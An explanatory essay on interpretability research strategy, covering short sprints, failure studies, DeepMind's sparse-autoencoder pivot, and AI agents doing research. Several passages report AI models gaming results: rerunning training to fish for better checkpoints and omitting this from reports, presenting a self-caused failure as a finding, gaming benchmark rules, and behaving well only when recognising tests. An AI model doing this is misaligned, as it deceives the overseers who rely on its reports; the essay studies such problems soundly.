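The first was about multiplication. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers by representing them partly as angles, and BorisTheBrave wondered whether models multiply in a similar way, using logarithms. A direction in the model's activity did track the logarithm of a number, but removing it didn't significantly affect the model's answers, and there was no sign of the angles. BorisTheBrave explains that multiplication is probably different, partly because logarithms are hard for this kind of model to compute.

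Another project studied how models memorise facts, a problem Nanda had told BorisTheBrave was "cursed". Small models trained on random true-or-false facts stored about two bits per parameter, which was already a standard result. The project did suggest that the problem is so hard because what a model learns depends on coincidences among the random facts, so there may be no meaningful structure to find. A better search of earlier work might have saved some time, but the explanation could still help someone else decide whether to try the problem.

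For the third, BorisTheBrave experimented with a new, simpler sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret. One change improved its reconstruction error by 10%. But BorisTheBrave stopped because the parts it found didn't seem good enough to justify more work, and there were other things to do. This is close to the decision Nanda recommends at the end of a sprint, since a small gain on one measure wasn't a good enough reason to continue.

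A commenter objected that these were hardly failures, because most failed projects are never written up. The commenter wanted to hear about projects that had ended earlier, and about obvious blunders, since newcomers tend to repeat the same mistakes. That's a fair criticism of public lists of failures in general, because people publish the failures that are still interesting and leave out the embarrassing ones that might teach a beginner more.

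BorisTheBrave called the next list *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)* after complaints about the word "failed". One project tried to make a model give more weight to chosen parts of its instructions by adding a direction associated with capital letters. Early results were promising, but the method stopped working on a more advanced model, where any such change made the text less noticeable. A second attempt, which found the direction in a different way, had much the same result. Following Nanda's advice to start with small models would have produced the same early success. Tests on small models are good for catching ideas that fail everywhere, but they can miss problems that appear only in larger or better-trained models.

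### What separates people who fail repeatedly

Short attempts are useful only if people carry something over from one to the next. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, studied this with three very different sets of records:

- 776,721 applications for the NIH's standard research grant, by 139,091 scientists, from 1985 to 2015
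- 58,111 start-ups that received venture capital between 1970 and 2016, where success meant a stock market flotation or a high-value sale
- 170,350 attacks by 3,178 terrorist organisations between 1970 and 2017, where "success" meant killing at least one person

The last failure before a success was generally better than the first, though the evidence was weaker for start-ups. This would not happen if only luck mattered. Long runs of failure were also more common than luck alone would produce, whereas they would have been rarer if everyone had learned steadily.

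Yin's team built a model that lies between luck and steady learning. Each attempt has many parts, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application. For each part, a person either makes a new version, which gets a random score from 0 to 1, or reuses the best version from their last *k* attempts. If that best version scored *x*, the chance of making a new one is

*p* = (1 − *x*)^α

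so people are more likely to replace bad parts than good ones. A higher α means that they leave good parts alone more often.

In the model, a small difference in *k*, the number of past attempts someone looks back over, can lead to very different results. If *k* is below 1/α, people lose good versions soon after they find them, and their work stops improving. Above that threshold, they keep improving and get faster, because they have less to redo. For example, when α is 0.4 the threshold is 2.5, so someone who looks back over two attempts stagnates, while someone who looks back over three keeps improving. Looking back over four works as well as remembering every attempt.

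Several patterns in the records fit the model. People who eventually succeeded had failed about as many times as those who never succeeded, and their first attempts were about equally good. But the time between their failures kept getting shorter, while for the others it showed no clear trend. This difference was visible after only two or three failures. Those who later succeeded also improved between their first and second attempts, though the evidence for this was weak among NIH applicants (p = 0.09). The others showed no significant improvement.

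Yin and colleagues didn't observe which parts people reused, so that explanation comes from the model. The results also don't show that hurrying causes success, since someone with more money or better colleagues might both reapply faster and succeed more often. But they fit Nanda's advice to combine short projects with post-mortems. In the model, the people who stagnate work as hard as anyone but keep replacing parts that were already good. A researcher who changes topic every two weeks can avoid this by keeping the code, data and methods that worked.

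### How AI agents change the cost

AI agents can now run some research attempts for a small fraction of what a person's time costs. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents based on Anthropic's model Claude work on training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant doing no better than the weak model, and 1 meant doing as well as with correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour including computing.

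In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce faults such as deception and flattery in small models. The agents cost about $4 an hour in fees, not counting the cost of the chips, while human researchers were paid $150 an hour. People had submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and on all seven the best agent method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and each agent score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

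In both projects the agents had a clear score to improve, and even then success didn't always carry over. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best ideas on Anthropic's production system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

Agents have done worse when they had to produce a new idea and judge it themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, and gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the published method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while GPT-5.6 Sol left them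 out of its report. Newer models didn't match the published method either, even though they had probably seen it in training. Owen and Bye say, however, that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have.

Agents can also misread a failure. In a pilot experiment described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported this as a key finding about the models under test. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its employees. Agents can also mix real progress with false progress. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable cut the record time for training an image classifier from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds, but it also gamed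 the rules, so people had to do a lot of regrading.

Nanda's rules for avoiding false successes are therefore more important when agents do the work. Chen and colleagues built one of these rules into their system. Each agent had to describe its method before it saw any results, and a separate AI monitor checked the description against the code.

The earlier illustration shows why a quick test also has to be accurate. Suppose an agent reduces the researcher's time on each test from a week to a day, and rejects no good ideas. If it still catches 80% of bad ideas, the researcher's time per success falls from 46 weeks to 38. It has to catch at least 73% to improve on the slower test. If inflated results reduce this to 40%, the time per success rises to 85 weeks, because the researcher spends most of it on full projects that were never going to work.

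## A large research bet that disappointed

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the tool BorisTheBrave tried in one of the "failed" projects. In March 2025 the team reported that a much simpler method had outperformed the autoencoders, and the team turned to other work. This was a far bigger bet than the ones Nanda recommends as upside risk. He told 80,000 Hours that producing one public set of autoencoders took about 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as training GPT-3.

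### What a sparse autoencoder does

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers once hoped that each number would represent one concept, but many turned out to help represent several. Concepts seem to correspond more closely to directions, which are patterns across the whole list.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that searches for such directions without any labels to guide it. It rewrites a list of activations *x* as a sum of features:

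*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a feature's direction, each *f* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. There are commonly about 100,000 features, but on any one word nearly all of them should be inactive. Training therefore tries to minimise

reconstruction error + λ × (number of active features)

where λ sets the penalty for each active feature. The hope is that the few active features will each mean something a person can recognise.

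Early results were exciting. Anthropic researchers trained an autoencoder on a tiny one-layer model and found three separate features for Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. One of them picked out Base64 that encoded ordinary text rather than gibberish. Nanda hadn't expected this. If the method worked as well on large models, researchers could turn any set of activations into a readable list of concepts, which would make many other problems in the field far easier. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale autoencoders to larger models and do more basic science on them.

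The team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed the activations with a given number of active features. New designs improved this score, but nobody knew how high it needed to be. Nanda points out that if a model keeps 90% of its performance when it runs on the reconstruction, researchers still don't know whether the autoencoder can detect deception, which might need 99% or might depend on something else.

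The score can also reward worse features. Suppose a model represents both "this word starts with E" and "this word is elephant". On the word "elephant", both features should be active, but the autoencoder can activate only one by storing the letter information in the elephant feature. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower, but the other feature now means "starts with E, except for elephant". With enough exceptions, that feature becomes useless for finding words that start with E. Researchers call this feature absorption, and later designs have reduced it.

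In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. That changed when the team began asking what it could do with the technique.

### The March 2025 results

Smith, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and colleagues tested whether autoencoders could help detect when a user wanted something harmful. The detectors also had to work on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

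The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples. It gives each activation a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *c*

The autoencoder-based detectors worked the same way but used only one or a few features instead of the raw activations. The team expected them to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use every activation, so it might pick up coincidences in the training data, whereas a few readable features should capture only what matters.

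The training set had 4,046 examples and four jailbreaks. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and included two jailbreaks the detectors hadn't been trained on. Some of these prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. On this scale, 0.5 is chance, and 0.999 means the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A detector using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team wondered whether its autoencoders had seen too little chat data, but further training on chats closed only about half the gap.

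Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. Its score fell by only about 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts. The autoencoder was therefore discarding information, and this hurt the probe most on the prompts where the team had expected an advantage.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda, also found no consistent advantage over simpler methods across many datasets, including some with few examples or wrong labels. They wrote in a post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that promising results kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong alternative. Other groups had disappointing results when they used autoencoders to make models forget things or to steer their behaviour.

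Nanda's team decided to give basic research on autoencoders lower priority. It kept them as a tool because they had done well when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. In the harmful-intent project, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well without recognising harm. The team corrected the data, which also helped the linear probes, so the final comparison somewhat understates what the autoencoders contributed. However, Kantamneni's team found flaws of this kind with a simpler method.

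Autoencoders also did well in a contest run by Sam Marks and others at Anthropic, in which teams looked for a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. A team with an autoencoder won so quickly that its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. But Marks later noted that searching the training data by meaning also worked well.

### Judging the bet by Nanda's rules

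Marks thought the harmful-intent experiment was a poor test of autoencoders, because even a perfect one, with every concept cleanly separated, might not beat a linear probe. In his view, the team had instead tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts. Smith and colleagues accept much of this. They couldn't tell whether their autoencoders were badly trained or whether "harmful intent" isn't made up of a few basic concepts.

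The objection is a good reason not to conclude much from that one experiment, but the team replied that it hadn't done so. Several practical tests had failed, a growing number of flaws were known, and most of the successes were in narrow or contrived settings. If the method were as powerful as people had hoped, good uses should have been easier to find.

Nanda tells researchers to look for the quickest test of whatever assumption makes a topic interesting. For example, in a few minutes anyone can type a sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing autoencoder features, and check whether the active features have clear meanings. Smith and colleagues say that they often don't seem to. That was enough to cast doubt on the hope of a complete, readable breakdown, though not on more modest uses.

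The comparison with linear probes would have been more informative, and the team could have run a rough version as soon as it had a working autoencoder for a chat model. Linear probes are much older than mechanistic interpretability and take very little compute to train. If the autoencoders had done worse at first, that wouldn't have justified stopping, because they were still improving. But the team could have repeated the test on each new design to see whether better reconstruction was closing the gap. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on useful tasks, which the team could probably have found out months earlier.

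The failure still showed that linear probes were accurate enough, and needed little enough compute, to consider for monitoring models in everyday use, though nobody yet knew how well they would work against people trying to evade them. It also gave researchers a rough rule for using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts and simpler tools to detect known ones. Nanda says he is now much less confident that he can predict which sophisticated techniques will matter.

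The team shared all this in an informal post, including training variations that made no difference and would have been hard to turn into a paper. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had written the post slightly provocatively to shift the field's priorities, and that people often wrongly concluded from it that autoencoders were useless. The bet still comes close to what Freeman means by a graceful failure, since other researchers could use the lessons and the team went on to other projects.

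### Two weeks, then a check

In December 2025 Nanda's team published a general account of how it now worked. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives up complete reverse-engineering of models as the team's main aim and recommends a process with four parts:

1. Choose a goal that matters for making advanced AI safe and suits the skills of interpretability researchers. The team calls this a North Star.
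2. Find a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that stands in for the goal. Success on it should convince the researcher that the goal is closer.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or training a linear probe, and invent new ones only if these fail.
4. If there is no obvious task, explore freely in a promising setting for about two weeks, then look for a task that can confirm the findings. If there isn't one, try another approach or another project. Anyone who wants more time should set a new limit, and do so only once.

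The team's main example is a problem Anthropic had with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but largely because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. The goal is to stop future models from acting differently when tested. Nobody can study those models yet, so the proxy task is to suppress the behaviour in a current model.

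Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one implying a test and the other a real user. The difference gave them a direction for "this is a test", which they subtracted as the model worked:

new activations = *x* − *c* × (*x*ₜₑₛₜ − *x*ᵣₑₐₗ)

The constant *c* sets the strength of the change. With the direction removed, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Autoencoders did no better than this single subtraction, although Nanda's team would have predicted an improvement.

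If the direction also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the 8% instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but says researchers have to check. Subtracting a random direction, the control that exposed the problem with RMU, would show whether any disturbance has the same effect. It couldn't rule out that this particular direction contained something related to misbehaviour.

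Proxy tasks can mislead in the same way as reconstruction scores. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and still miss real deception. The team therefore recommends regularly asking how a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal.

A project by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin shows how free exploration can lead to a task. They compared an ordinary language model with a version trained to reason, and found that the two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered. The ordinary model could also reconsider fairly well when prompted at the right moment. So they built a hybrid in which the reasoning model determined only when to reconsider, and the ordinary model wrote the text. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning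 model's performance, which was good evidence for their explanation.

### The case for slower work

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic began the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, not by choosing a proxy task. Lindsey likes measurable tasks as a final check but is wary of relying on them earlier. In another project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is before they found a direction that seemed to represent it. Google DeepMind's team concedes that looking for proxy tasks from the start might have led nowhere. But it replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is plenty to discover, and that most researchers can't count on either advantage.

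A commenter named Richard objected more broadly that it's nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had the theories. Asking researchers for a plan that produces useful results within ten years may therefore steer them away from the most valuable work. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps.

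Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, cites Galileo, who improved the telescope and impressed the Venetian Senate by spotting distant ships. He had no practical reason to point it at the sky, where he found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was already trying to settle deep questions of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected story is less of a problem for Nanda, since Galileo had a clear question and an observation that could help answer it, but it still counts against judging research by whether anyone can name a practical use.

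Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gives the most detailed defence of ambitious work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares simple methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. The fix may hold for a while, but nobody knows when it will fail. Future AI systems may be very different from today's, so Gao wants to understand why a safety method works, which could at least help people tell when it is about to break.

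He also rejects the idea that ambitious work has no feedback. Researchers can identify a small set of components they think produces a behaviour, disable everything else and see whether the behaviour remains. In 2022, the explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. That is a large improvement, but the comparison isn't exact, because the team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 work explained an existing one. Gao says every current method still scores zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised.

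A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that anyone could fully understand a model. Being sure that an explanation is right would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model, which means understanding all of it. Another commenter defended the attempt, arguing that training a model against a simple detector encourages it to hide what the detector looks for. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade and would help developers correct the cause.

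Comparing everything with simple methods also carries a risk. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the work that survives will be whatever outscored those methods, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. Sparse autoencoders came out of the ambitious approach, and even their critics now use them to generate hypotheses. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that this argument is fairly reasonable, though he doesn't agree with it.

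In reply, Nanda and his team agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do, because they enjoy it. They describe the two-week limit as a time to decide consciously what to do next. Someone who sees signs of progress can continue, and someone who doesn't can try a new approach to the same hard problem. Slower kinds of research need longer limits. Nanda also thinks a method that will be useful in two years is probably good for something now. He finds it hard to argue with people who say a losing method will catch up next year, because no present result could prove them wrong.

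This answers the objection that early checks rule out hard problems, but it doesn't settle what counts as progress, since a deep idea and a dead end may look the same after two weeks. The team's broad definition of a task helps here, because correctly predicting how a model will respond to a change can be enough. Gao's experiments would often meet that standard, but they would fit less well with the team's preference for current, capable models over small artificial ones.

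### Whether Nanda became less ambitious

Nanda's team answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether they are giving up. They have given up on complete reverse-engineering, but they still want to help make advanced AI safe and think their new approach is more likely to achieve that. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he used to see a low chance of interpretability being an enormous success, and now sees a high chance of it being a medium one.

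Nanda has therefore become less ambitious about how much researchers can understand, and turned that ambition toward practical results. Whether this was the better bet depends on numbers nobody knows. Suppose full understanding would be worth 100 units and useful partial tools 20, with a 60% chance of getting the tools. Pursuing the tools is then worth 12 units on average, so pursuing full understanding is better only if its chance of success is above 12%. Two well-informed people could easily put that chance at 5% and 20%. A field with many teams can also make both bets, and Nanda's team thinks complete reverse-engineering should remain one bet among many.

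*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) gives each side some support. It accepts that many autoencoder features are not interpretable or useful in practice, and suggests either rethinking the basic units researchers look for or letting users question and edit models in ordinary language. But it warns that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what is happening inside the model, and calls for deeper checks of the mechanism. Nanda's team tries simple methods first, including reading that reasoning.

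Gao hopes to produce a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, as a step towards larger ones. Success would show that the ambitious approach can get much further than Nanda expects. But it would change the priorities of Nanda's team only if it also led to something that beats simple methods on a current model, such as a better way to find a hidden goal.
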